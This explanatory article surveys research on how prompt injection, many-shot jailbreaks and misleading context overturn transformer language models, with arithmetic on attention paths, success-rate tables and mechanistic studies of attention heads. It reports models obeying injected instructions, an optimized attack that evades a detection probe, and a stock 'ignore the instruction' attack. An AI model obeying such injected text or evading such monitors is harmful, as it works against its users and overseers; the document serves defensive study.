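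Some recent models have much less stored material to go back to because they replace most attention layers with state-space layers, which keep one running state and update it at every token. Each new token can shrink what earlier tokens left behind. If each of the attacker's three tokens cuts the request's contribution to a tenth, only a thousandth of it is left. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) describes short triggers that irreversibly overwrite much of the stored information, and suggests that attention layers in a mixed model may recover some of it. But a mixed model can have few attention layers. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B has only four, along with 21 state-space layers.

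### Counting routes

Transformers inherited their residual connections from image-recognition networks, and the best-known count of routes comes from those. In a residual network, each block adds its output to a running vector,

$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1}),$$

so information can pass through block $i$ or skip it. With three blocks there are eight possible paths, and with $n$ blocks there are $2^n$. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested what happens when some of the paths disappear. Deleting one block removes half of them, yet deleting almost any single block from a trained 54-block network made no noticeable difference. An older kind of network with only one path fell to chance when it lost any layer. After the researchers deleted ten blocks at random, about one path in a thousand remained, but the error rate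 was still only around 20%.

Most of these paths seem to do very little, so the network probably has much less redundancy than their number suggests. Veit and colleagues found that nearly all the training signal came through paths 10 to 34 layers deep, which make up roughly 0.5% of the total. The paths also share blocks, and each block receives the sum of everything before it, so a later block can't compare the paths as separate channels. The experiment is evidence only about random loss, because a deleted block adds nothing to the running vector, whereas a contaminated one can add something the attacker wants there.

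Paths between positions are easier to connect to an attack. In the ten-token example, a route is the list of positions that information occupies after each layer, ignoring the choice of head. Each step either stays at the same position or moves to a later one. In a 32-layer model, about 350 million routes lead from the user's four tokens to the output, against about 435,000 from the attacker's three. Earlier tokens have more routes because there are more positions where a route can stop on the way, while token 10 has only one route. Barbero, Banino and colleagues prove in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) that the output's sensitivity to a token is at most proportional to a sum over these routes, each weighted by the attention along it.

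The 800-to-1 ratio overstates the user's advantage, because only about 59,000 of the user's routes stay within positions 1 to 4 until they reach position 10. The others pass through states at positions 5 to 9, which the attacker can influence. Barbero and colleagues also simplify their proof by treating attention weights as independent of the input, but an attacker may be trying solely to change those weights.

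### Attention flow

Some routes carry much more than others, which a simple count of routes ignores. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) treat the model as a network of pipes whose capacities are the attention weights. They average these weights across the heads in each layer, halve them, and add 0.5 to each position's weight on itself to represent the residual connection. A maximum-flow algorithm then finds the most that could pass between an input token and the output without exceeding any pipe's capacity or losing anything at the joints.

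Take a two-layer model with three positions, for the request, the email and the output. Suppose these are the capacities after the adjustment:

| Layer and reading position | From the request | From the email | From the output position |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Layer 1, request | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, email | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Layer 1, output | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, output | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

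The request can reach the output in three ways. It can stay at its own position in layer 1 and be read by the output position in layer 2, which carries at most 0.1. It can go through the email's position, where the narrower pipe also carries 0.1. Or the output position can read it in layer 1 and keep it, which carries 0.2. These routes share no pipes, so together they carry 0.4. A cut is a set of pipes whose removal separates the request from the output, and no flow can exceed the capacity of any cut. The 0.1 pipe in layer 2 and the 0.1 and 0.2 pipes that leave the request in layer 1 form a cut with a total capacity of 0.4, so 0.4 is the maximum flow.

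For the email, the maximum is 0.5, with 0.3 through its own position and 0.2 through the output position. If every pipe had a capacity of 1 instead, the same calculation would count disjoint routes. The request would then have three and the email two, which reverses the ranking of which text is better connected. Only one of the request's three routes, which contributes 0.1, stays free of the attacker's influence until the output position reads it in layer 2, because the attacker can influence the positions on the other two routes from layer 1 on.

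Abnar and Zuidema tested attention flow on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out words one at a time to measure how much each one mattered. In the top layer, these effects had a rank correlation of 0.70 with attention flow and only 0.29 with raw attention weights. On a larger model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, attention flow had a correlation of only 0.14 with a different measure of importance. Neither model had a causal mask, and they warn that with one, attention flow would favor early tokens without a correction.

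Some problems remain even with that correction. Flow is conserved, as *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) sets out formally, so the amount entering a node must equal the amount leaving it. Information isn't conserved in this way, because an attention head can copy the same instruction to a thousand positions without using it up. The capacities are also specific to one input, so a different email would produce different ones. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) replaces the raw weights with a different set of capacities, but a maximum flow still measures only how much could get through, not whether the content favors the user's instruction or the attacker's.

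Attention weights can overstate or understate how much a piece of text can affect the output. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a head can put almost all its weight on a piece of text and pass none of it on, because the matrix that processes what the head reads may reduce it to zero. Another head may also cancel it exactly. They also construct a head that gives a piece of text about two billionths of its attention, although changing that text would flip the output. The weight is tiny only because of what the text currently contains, and with different content the text would get almost all of the head's attention.

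### What the redundancy theorems assume

Theorems about adversarial faults need a limit on what the opponent controls, such as $t$ routes or a fifth of the gates on each path. The causal mask sets no useful limit after the email, because a single hostile token can influence every later position in every layer, and every head at the output position may be able to read it. Some models have heads that read only a window of recent tokens, but other heads can relay what those miss. Training may keep the actual influence small, but no established method converts that learned tendency into a value of $t$.

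Routes through a transformer stay disjoint only for short stretches. Two heads that read the user's request in the same layer are separate components, but every head in the next layer reads their combined output. Routes at different positions can stay separate for longer, as long as the later position doesn't read the earlier one, but they still meet at the output.

Of the theorems' assumptions, a transformer comes closest to satisfying the one that inputs are clean. The user's words arrive unaltered, and if they come before the email, the mask keeps it from changing their stored states. But the message-passing theorems also assume that the receiver knows which route each message took, and a transformer has no equivalent guarantee. The word "send" starts as the same vector whether the user or the attacker wrote it, a token's position doesn't show who wrote it, and an attacker may be able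 to copy the markers. Pant and colleagues compared collections of developers' instructions with 50,000 user messages and found that 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in the instructions also appeared in the messages. The circuit theorems assume correct inputs, so they don't cover prompt injection.

Pant and colleagues conclude from this mixing that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible inside such a model. Their argument shows only that correct behavior on a finite set of training examples doesn't guarantee correct behavior on every rewording an attacker might try. It doesn't rule out a model that happens to behave correctly on every rewording.

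The assumption of a protected output fails most clearly. In a transformer, the output position counts the votes, and the attacker can influence that position from the first layer. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that information is also compressed most severely at the last position, even though only that position generates the next token. Every route ends in its final state, so cutting that state severs them all, however many clean routes lead there.

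### Possible influence and actual influence

By the strict definition, every assistant that reads the email has contaminated output, even if it resists every attack. Computer security has a similarly strict test called noninterference, which *AgentSecBench* (2026) adapts to AI agents. In its classical form, a system passes only if changing the protected input can never affect an observable output. An assistant that summarizes emails has to fail this test because different emails need different summaries. *AgentSecBench* therefore specifies which influence is allowed and checks whether the untrusted text has affected anything else.

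Another approach is to measure the amount of influence. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) reject zero influence as a standard because any token may weakly affect any later one. They instead use the mutual information $I(U;Y)$, which is how much the next token $Y$ would reveal about a small random disturbance $U$ added to the vectors for one piece of text. Computing this exactly is impractical for a large model, so they calculate an approximation that is an upper bound when the disturbance is small enough.

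Štorek and colleagues' main example is an assistant that screens job applicants. The company requires five years of experience, but one CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the assistant obeys. They estimate a flow of 82 bits from the hidden instruction into the recommendation, 27 bits from the company's criteria and 16 bits from everything else. These figures depend on the size of the disturbance, so their relative sizes mean more than their absolute values. All three texts could influence the recommendation, and the hidden instruction evidently influenced it most.

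Such measures have a blind spot when the model is confident. Xu and colleagues show that if the model gives its chosen token $y$ a probability of $p_y$, then a small change to a piece of text with vectors $u$ can shift that token's log-probability only at a rate of at most

$$\|\nabla_u \log p_y\| \le \sqrt{2}\,(1-p_y)\,\|J\|,$$

where $J$ describes how strongly the text affects the model's scores before it converts them into probabilities. At a probability of 99.9%, the factor $1-p_y$ is one thousandth, so the measured influence can be tiny even if the text decided the answer. An assistant that an attacker has thoroughly hijacked may be just this confident about sending the money.

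Xu and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on how much each attention head attends to a piece of text. They tested it on prompts from more than 2,000 families of open-source code projects. On the most confident fifth of outputs, it ranked a text the output had used above an unused one 91% to 96% of the time, compared with 63% to 75% for the method from *GIF* and 50% for guessing. The comparison is limited because a language model invented many of the values in the prompts, other models judged which ones the output had used, and the prompts were mostly ordinary text instead of attacks.

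In the same data, every inserted text received at least a little attention, but between 12% and 14% of the texts had no visible effect on the output. When the output did use a text, many attention heads had usually read it. In Qwen3-8B, typically more than 1,000 of the 1,152 heads gave such a text at least 1% of their attention. Direct reading by the positions that produce the output accounted for a median of 71% of the effect of removing a text, so for ordinary prompts the indirect routes matter less than their huge number suggests.

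*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proves that if a transformer's depth and parameters stay within fixed bounds, the influence of any single token on the prediction shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the input length $n$ grows. The constants are so large that this gives little protection at practical lengths. If a head's scores can range from −5 to 5, one token can still take half of the head's attention in an input of about 22,000 tokens. An injection also contains many tokens, and *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) shows that multiplying the scores by $\log n$ removes the limitation.

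A small experiment by Pant and colleagues shows that injected text can affect a model's output without giving the attacker control of it. They gave two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, a strict set of rules for a financial assistant and tried five standard injection techniques. Both models refused the harmful request every time, but the injected text changed the length, framing and refusal wording of their replies. A count of clean states would have given both models the same poor score as a model that obeyed the request.

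## How little adversarial context can overturn an answer

An attacker can influence a reply without controlling it. Injected text changed the wording of the financial assistants' replies, but the assistants still refused every harmful request. The attacker controls the reply only if the contaminated routes push harder toward the attacker's answer than the clean routes push toward the user's, because a transformer adds up its routes' outputs rather than choosing the answer most routes favor.

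A token's logit is the score the model gives it before converting scores into probabilities. The logits depend linearly on the residual stream, apart from a normalization step that first rescales the final vector, so each component makes its own contribution to every logit. Computing these contributions one by one is called direct logit attribution.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used this method to study how the open model Pythia 2.8B names the country where the Colosseum is located. Some attention heads attend to the word "Colosseum" and raise the logits of things connected with it, such as Italy and Rome. Others attend to the word "country" and raise the logits of many countries, including Italy and Spain. A third kind does both, and the feed-forward layers also raise the logits of countries in general. Most of these components couldn't reliably produce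 the answer alone, but they all add to Italy's logit, so it ends up the highest. Some components also raise the logits of irrelevant answers. For example, one head adds to the logit of "basketball" whenever the prompt mentions Michael Jordan, even if the question is about his country, though the other components normally outweigh it.

### Adding versus voting

Suppose ten heads each contribute +1 toward following the user's instruction, and the model follows it if the total is positive. If an attacker changes one head's contribution to −12, the total becomes 9 − 12 = −3. The model then follows the attacker, even though the other nine heads still push toward the user's instruction and would win a majority vote.

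More generally, let a model have $n$ routes, of which the attacker captures $t$. Each clean route pushes $m$ toward the user's instruction, and each captured route can push at most $B$ the other way. The user's instruction is certain to win only if

$$(n-t)\,m > t\,B, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{t}{n} < \frac{m}{m+B}.$$

If $B = m$, the model can tolerate any captured share below one half, which again gives the majority threshold of $2t+1$ routes. If $B = 12m$, the captured share has to stay below one thirteenth, so the model needs 14 routes to survive the capture of one and 27 to survive the capture of two, compared with three and five when votes are equal.

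This inequality is an illustration, not a published result about language models. It assumes that the routes are separate and equally strong, and it probably overestimates how well the model can resist an attack. An attacker can also reduce $m$, since text that draws attention away from the user's request weakens the heads that still attend to it. A captured head in an early layer can also pass misleading information to clean heads in later layers, which the inequality ignores.

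The final normalization doesn't help, because dividing −3 by a positive number leaves it negative. Normalization does keep $B$ finite. Each head reads normalized vectors and its attention weights add up to one, so its learned matrices limit the size of its output. That limit may be many times the head's usual contribution, unless the designer has deliberately restricted each head's influence.

Without any such limit, a single captured contributor can control the result. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for distributed training, where many computers each propose a change to a model's parameters and a server combines the proposals. If the server uses any linear combination, such as an average, an attacker who controls one computer and knows the other proposals can submit one that cancels them out and produces the result he wants.

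The server can protect itself with rules that limit the influence of extreme values. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) describes several, including the median and the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging the rest. For some training problems, the trimmed mean has a proven guarantee if the attacker controls fewer than half of the computers. Applied to the ten heads, it would drop the −12 and one of the +1s, leaving eight values with an average of +1. A standard transformer has no such step when it combines its heads, so it adds the full −12.

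### Reliable components that get outweighed

A sum can also go wrong without an attacker. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) examined how seven language models close parentheses in short lines of Python. Each line needs one to four closing parentheses, and the models have a separate token for each answer. Every model got the one- and two-parenthesis versions right, but all four GPT-2 models failed every time on lines that needed four.

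Rai and colleagues then measured which of the four tokens each head and each feed-forward neuron favored. Most components that did well on the task did well on only one version of it. In CodeLlama 7B, 34 of the 1,024 heads reached 70% accuracy on at least one version, but only one did so on all four. That head was right almost 100% of the time, while the full model averaged 96%. The model would have done slightly better using this head alone, because the other components' contributions lowered its accuracy.

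The failing models also had reliable heads, but the rest of the model outweighed them. When Rai and colleagues multiplied the output of ten such heads in GPT-2 XL by at most two, accuracy on the hardest lines rose from 0% to about 100%. In Pythia 6.9B, strengthening either of two separate sets of four heads was enough to reach about 100%. The number of reliable heads was therefore a poor guide to whether a model would answer correctly, which depended on how strongly those heads influenced the output compared with everything else in the model.

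This is good evidence for the additive picture, with some limits. The researchers used synthetic code and chose which heads to strengthen using several hundred examples with known answers. They also acknowledge that adding up contributions may miss components that work by suppressing others. One of their experiments shows that the picture is incomplete. Strengthening ten well-chosen heads brought GPT-2 Medium to about 100%, but strengthening five more that work at earlier positions brought it down to 4%. Those five heads can't affect the output directly, so they must have lowered the result by changing the input to later components.

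A false statement in the context can outweigh what a model knows. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model favored the false answer over the true one in 96% of 10,000 cases. Attention layers contributed more to this outcome than feed-forward layers. The attention heads that favored the true answer worked mostly by lowering the score of "Google" rather than raising the score of "Apple".

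Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment and found a flaw in the data. Without the false statement, GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, so in many of the other cases the model had no known fact to override. On a corrected set, the true answer still beat the false one only 5% of the time. When they made two of the model's 144 attention heads attend five times as strongly to the false word, those heads suppressed it more strongly, and the true answer beat it 46% of the time.

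Two heads could therefore determine the answer in a large share of the cases in GPT-2 small. In Llama 3.1 8B, a larger and newer model, similar changes to one or two heads raised the share of true answers from 15% to only 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues leave open whether influence is more evenly spread across heads in that model or whether their method failed to find the heads that matter.

The 96% figure also overstates how easily context overturns these models' answers. "Redefine" can reasonably be read as a request to accept the new statement, and the prompt repeats the sentence almost word for word, so the model can give the false answer just by copying. When Dotsinski and colleagues asked "What company developed iPhone?" instead, GPT-2 small gave the true answer about half the time. Replacing only "Redefine" mattered much less, and even with "Fact Check" the rate of true answers was only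 3%. None of these models was trained to follow instructions or rank one source above another, as today's assistants are.

Suppressing the planted false answer doesn't necessarily restore the true one. In the question format, strengthening the same two heads left only 175 planted answers out of 4,329, but in about 1,400 cases the model gave an answer that was neither true nor planted.

### One example that can force any prediction

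An attacker who controls only one item in the context can overturn the answer of one very simple kind of transformer, as Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) proved in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*. They used linear regression to study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its input without any change to its parameters. Each example pairs a list of numbers $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights are hidden and change from one input to the next, so the model has to work them out from the examples to predict the label for a new list, $x_{\text{query}}$.

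Their theorem covers a transformer with a single layer of linear attention, which leaves out the step that makes attention weights positive and forces them to add up to one. After training, this model's prediction from $M$ examples is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\, x_i^{\top} W x_{\text{query}},$$

where $W$ is a matrix of learned numbers. This is a plain sum with one term for each example. An attacker who can replace one example can therefore work out what the other terms add up to, and choose his own term so that the prediction is whatever he wants.

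A case with single numbers instead of lists shows how. Let $W = 1$ and let all 40 examples have $x = 1$ and $y = 2$, so that the model predicts 2 for a new $x$ of 1. If the attacker wants it to predict −5, the 40 labels have to add up to −200. The 39 honest labels add up to 78, so he sets the last one to −278. With more honest examples, he could still succeed, but he would need a more extreme label. In the theorem, he can keep either the label or the list of numbers looking normal and make only the other unusual.

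The theorem shows that a model can learn a task well from ordinary data and still have no way to detect and discard an outlier. It doesn't show that one hostile sentence can take over an assistant, because it relies on an attacker who can enter any number, however extreme, whereas text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The theorem's model also lacks the normalization that limits what a head in a real language model can contribute.

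To get closer to real models, Anwar and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers with GPT-2's architecture on the same regression task, with 40 examples in each input. They optimized their attacks using full access to the model. Changing the list of numbers in a single example could bring the prediction very close to the attacker's target. When they changed only labels, they usually had to change several. Attacks calculated for the linear model made these transformers' predictions worse but didn't steer them to the chosen number, so the transformers must have learned to compute something other than the plain sum.

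Training on attacked inputs helped considerably. Models trained against attacks on three examples were also much more resistant to attacks on seven. A short round of this training at the end worked about as well as including it from the start. The training made predictions on clean inputs moderately worse when the attacks used in it changed labels, but only slightly worse when they changed the lists of numbers. Adding layers did not consistently help.

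Longer inputs made the models more robust to an attacker who could change a fixed number of examples, but not to one who could change a fixed share of them. The inequality for captured routes also depends on a share, because it limits the ratio $t/n$. If the same holds for text, a long system prompt would give little protection against an attacker whose document grows with it. However, the result comes from a regression task with 40 examples, which is weak evidence about documents.

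### True statements that mislead

An attacker may be able to overturn a model's answer using only true statements, an effect called context hijacking. GPT-2 normally completes "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis". In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put copies of the true sentence "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball" before this prompt. GPT-2 small answered "basketball" after two copies, GPT-2 medium after eight, and GPT-2 large after eleven.

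These models have 12, 24 and 36 layers. Li and colleagues developed a theory of why depth might help. In their setting, the model sorts points into two classes. The boundary between the classes varies from one input to the next, but it stays close to an average boundary that the model can memorize during training. The attacker takes the point on the boundary closest to the query, gives it the opposite label, and fills the context with $N$ copies of this misleading example. The context contains no honest examples, so the model has only its memory to counter the attack.

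Like the regression theorem, the analysis uses linear attention. Li and colleagues prove that a model with $L$ linear attention layers can reproduce $L$ steps of gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts a rule to fit the examples better. The model starts from the memorized boundary, and each layer moves it a little toward the attacker's examples. The best step size is roughly proportional to $1/(nL)$, where $n$ is the number of examples in each training input, so deeper models and models trained on longer inputs take smaller steps.

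A small number of copies hardly affects the model, which stays close to its memory. For larger numbers, if $d$ is the number of coordinates that describe each point, the error rate is at most

$$c_1 - c_2\left(1 - \frac{Nd}{nL}\right)^{L},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants, and the fraction is correct only up to constant and logarithmic factors. The bound gets worse as $N$ grows and better as $n$ or $L$ grows.

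Depth helps less than this may suggest. If we ignore the unknown factors and set $Nd/n = 0.5$, the term in brackets, raised to the power $L$, is 0.5 for one layer, 0.586 for four and 0.597 for eight. It never exceeds about 0.607 at any depth. If the attacker doubles the number of copies, the figure for eight layers drops to 0.344, much worse than the 0.5 that a single layer achieves against the original number. In this formula, the attacker can easily offset any advantage of depth by adding more copies.

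Li and colleagues also trained small linear transformers, and the results matched their theory. As the number of misleading examples rose, accuracy fell toward 50%, the level of random guessing, but it stayed higher in the deeper models. Anwar and colleagues had found no benefit from depth, but their attacker could change examples in any way, while Li and colleagues' attacker could only repeat one borderline example. Depth may help only against the weaker attack. The GPT-2 results don't settle whether depth helps, because the larger versions also have more heads in each layer and many more parameters.

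### How success grows with the amount of hostile text

The amount of adversarial text is easier to vary than the number of internal pathways it compromises. The two aren't the same, because a single sentence can reach more than a thousand attention heads, and twelve sentences may all act through the same few. Experiments that vary the amount of text can still show whether models have a threshold below which they are safe.

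In an early experiment, Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) asked a version of Google's PaLM 2 to solve $2+2=Z$ after lines stating that $Z=10$ (*Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*). The ordinary model preferred 10 after very few of these lines. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to harden the model, rewarding it for answering correctly despite misleading arguments written by another model. The hardened model preferred 4 until the context contained thousands of copies of the false line.

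Training had greatly increased the amount of text the attacker needed, but the protection was brittle. Changing a few characters at the end of the prompt undid much of it on some attacks and made the model safer on others. Too much hardening also damaged other abilities, including simple text copying. Freeman and colleagues found no clear sign that larger models resisted better. PaLM 2 is several generations old, so the thousands of copies are weak evidence of what a current model would tolerate.

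Later work has looked mainly at jailbreaks, in which the attacker tries to get a model to answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. In many-shot jailbreaking, he fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with such requests, and the model continues the pattern. Anil and colleagues, who first described the method, found a power law in several models, and *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated it in Llama 3.1 8B. The power law relates the number of examples $k$ to the probability $p$ of the harmful response:

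$$-\log p \approx C\,k^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. Each doubling of $k$ shrinks the left-hand side by the same proportion. Suppose, for example, that each doubling shrinks it by a quarter and that the harmful response starts with a probability of one in a million. One doubling raises the probability to about one in 32,000, and a second raises it to about one in 2,400. A curve of this shape has no safe threshold, because every added example makes the harmful response somewhat more likely.

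More recent models follow a similar trend. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, measured how often harmful requests succeeded after different mixtures of hostile examples, in which the assistant complies, and harmless ones, which support its normal behavior. These are their attack success rates for text:

| Hostile examples | Harmless examples | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
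|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 10.8% | 19.3% | 21.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 12.2% | 16.5% | 25.8% |
| 4 | 4 | 28.6% | 30.1% | 38.5% |
| 4 | 0 | 29.2% | 37.6% | 43.5% |
| 6 | 2 | 34.8% | 36.1% | 50.3% |
| 8 | 0 | 35.7% | 40.1% | 53.1% |
| 12 | 0 | 46.9% | 50.5% | 61.7% |

Four hostile examples nearly tripled the jailbreak success rate against GPT-5.4 and about doubled it against the other two models. Twelve examples raised it to roughly half or more for all three. The attacker writes the whole conversation in these jailbreaks, so the rates don't measure how often the same amount of text would succeed if hidden in an email.

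Zhang and colleagues explain the trend with another sum. They suppose that the model weighs a harmful mode of behavior against a safe one, and that each example adds evidence for one of them. If $\lambda$ is the probability of the harmful mode before any examples, then after $k_h$ hostile and $k_b$ harmless examples its log-odds are

$$\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + k_h\,\alpha - k_b\,\beta,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are now the average weights of a hostile and a harmless example. This resembles the inequality for captured routes, but it adds up pieces of text instead of components. Zhang and colleagues also looked at internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B under different contexts and found that two clusters described them better than one, three or four. That is consistent with two modes, but it doesn't show that the model adds up evidence in this way.

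The success rates fit the formula only roughly. If the success rate equals the probability of the harmful mode, each of the first four hostile examples adds about 0.31 to GPT-5.4's log-odds, while each of the next eight adds about 0.10. Zhang and colleagues allow for some leveling off, since similar examples partly repeat the same evidence and the harmful mode doesn't always produce a harmful answer.

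In the table, a harmless example also appears to have less effect than a hostile one. With four hostile examples in the context, adding four harmless ones lowered Gemini 3.5's rate from 37.6% to 30.1%. By the same calculation, one hostile example had about as much effect as three harmless ones in Gemini 3.5, and about five in Qwen3-VL-8B. The margins of error are wide, and the harmless examples made almost no difference for GPT-5.4, so no single ratio fits all three models.

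Harmless text can still weaken an attack if there is enough of it in the right place. When Zhang and colleagues inserted eight harmless examples directly before the final request, the attack's success rate against Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 53% to 36%, but the model's average score on ordinary benchmarks also fell by nearly two points. Spreading the attack examples over several turns of a conversation makes them only slightly less effective. Eight attack examples spread out this way succeeded 47% of the time against the same model, compared with 53% when they all came at once.

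## Where injected instructions take over

Researchers can't tell from success rates which components an attack acts through. To find out, they need a model whose internal states they can read and edit, so the evidence comes from open models, most of them small by current standards. Much of this evidence is correlational. An attention head may behave differently when an attack succeeds, but the difference could be a cause of the takeover, a result of it or a side effect. To show that it is a cause, researchers have to alter the head's activity and check whether the model's behavior changes.

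### Heads that turn away from the instruction

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) published an early study of attention during attacks, *Attention Tracker*. They gave Llama 3 8B inputs that each contained an instruction and some data, with and without an injected instruction in the data. For every head, they added up the attention from the last position to the original instruction. In certain heads, this total dropped sharply when the data contained an injection, and the attention moved to the injected instruction. This shift, which they call the distraction effect, was larger for the kinds of attack that succeeded more often.

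To pick out these heads, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, then made attacked copies by appending a basic command to ignore the instruction. A head qualifies if

$$\mu_N - k\,\sigma_N > \mu_A + k\,\sigma_A,$$

where $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ are the mean and standard deviation of its attention to the instruction on normal inputs, $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the same for attacked inputs, and $k$ sets how clearly the two groups must separate. Suppose a head gives the instruction 60% of its attention on normal inputs and 10% on attacked ones, with standard deviations of 5 and 4 points. For $k = 4$, the left side is 40% and the right side is 26%, so the head qualifies.

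With that setting, three of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B (0.3%) qualified. Low attention to the instruction in these three heads predicted attacks with an AUROC of 0.986. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Using about 20 heads together worked just as well, but a single head scored 0.869 and all 1,024 together scored 0.821. Most heads still shifted away from the instruction to some degree. With $k = 0$, which requires only that a head's average attention to the instruction be lower under attack, 83.5% of all heads qualified.

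Any extra text can take a share of a head's attention, so some drop in attention to the instruction is unavoidable. But longer harmless data lowered it only slightly, so this dilution probably explains little of the effect. In all five models that Hung and colleagues tested, most of the selected heads were in the first few layers or the middle ones. The depth of these heads seems to vary in newer models too. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' stored memories, found the most predictive head in the first layer of Qwen-3.6-35B but in layer 14 of Gemma-4-E2B.

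This evidence doesn't show that the heads cause the takeover. Hung and colleagues didn't switch any of them off, and a model might attend to the attacker's text because it had already adopted the attacker's task in an earlier layer. Some developers are still trying to control such heads directly, for example with the learned attention gates in *Heads of Security* (2026).

### Detecting an injection and predicting a takeover

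A model can also show the distraction effect without obeying the injection. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, separated the two by calculating a ratio for every head,

$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}}},$$

where $S_{\text{ins}}$ and $S_{\text{data}}$ are the attention that the last position pays to the developer's instruction and to the data. They trained two linear probes on these ratios. One detects whether an injection is present. The other looks only at attacked inputs and predicts whether the model will obey. Both probes had a penalty that sets the weights of most heads to zero.

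Qin and colleagues detected injected instructions with an AUROC of 1.000 on each of the six models tested. In Qwen3-8B, detection took only about 10 of the 1,152 heads. Predicting whether that model would obey the instructions typically took 100 to 300 heads, and the average AUROC for prediction across models and tasks was 0.953. When they used the detection score to predict obedience, the AUROC fell to 0.707. The detection and prediction probes relied on largely different heads. For a summarization task in Mistral-Nemo, detection used seven heads, mostly in early layers, while prediction used 149, mainly in middle and deep layers.

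The gap is clearest in a test where Qwen3-8B had to judge the sentiment of 500 texts that contained injections. With the plainest developer instruction, 178 attacks succeeded, but none did with the two most protective ones, which repeated the task and added explicit safety rules. Attention Tracker and the detection probe still flagged all 500 texts. The injections had evidently drawn attention away from the instruction every time, yet the model did its original task, so distraction in these heads is not enough for a takeover.

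The attention heads that the second probe reads may not carry out a takeover either. Qin and colleagues let an attacker see the probe's scores and optimize text to evade it. Qwen3-8B then followed the injected instructions in 45 of 50 attacks, and the probe missed 12 of those. These 12 attacks took over the model without producing enough of the usual attention pattern for the probe to detect them.

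### Cutting heads off from the injected text

*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran causal tests on Qwen3.5-27B using 90 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle office work, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace chat. The attack had succeeded in 28 cases, partly succeeded in 30 and failed in 32. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers use ordinary attention, with 24 heads each. The other 48 carry information forward in a running state, much as state-space layers do.

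The last position attended considerably more to successful injections than to failed ones, mostly between layers 31 and 47 and in a handful of heads. Chen and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the injected text in the five ordinary attention layers in that range, and kept the block on while the model wrote its response. The agent no longer took the malicious action in 9 of the 28 successful cases (32%). The same block in seven earlier layers, from 3 to 27, reversed 4 cases (14%), and in four later layers, from 51 to 63, it reversed 3 (11%).

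The experiment shows that reading the injected text in those five layers helped cause some of the takeovers. It gives weaker evidence that these layers matter more than the others, because with only 28 cases, the difference between nine reversals and four could be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues also tried turning the attention up or down instead of blocking it. In the same five layers, they added a constant $b$ to the scores that heads at the last position gave the injected text. If the text originally had a weight of $w$, its new weight is

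$$w' = \frac{w\,e^{b}}{1 - w + w\,e^{b}}.$$

For a text with 10% of a head's attention, $b = -5$ lowers the weight to 0.07% and $b = 5$ raises it to 94%. At $b = 10$, the text gets more than 99.9%. The outcomes changed as follows:

| Constant added | Successful attacks that stopped working (of 28) | Failed attacks that started working (of 32) | Partial successes that became full ones (of 30) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
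| −10 | 10 | not tested | 0 |
| −5 | 6 | not tested | 0 |
| −2 | 2 | not tested | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | not tested | 0 |
| +1 | not tested | 5 | 1 |
| +2 | not tested | 7 | 2 |
| +5 | not tested | 8 | 7 |
| +10 | not tested | 15 | 12 |

They interpret this as a threshold effect, in which injected text competes for attention and the model switches from refusing to obeying once that text gets enough. This fits the model's next-token predictions, which were confident in both successful and failed cases but uncertain in partial ones, as if the partial cases lay near the threshold.

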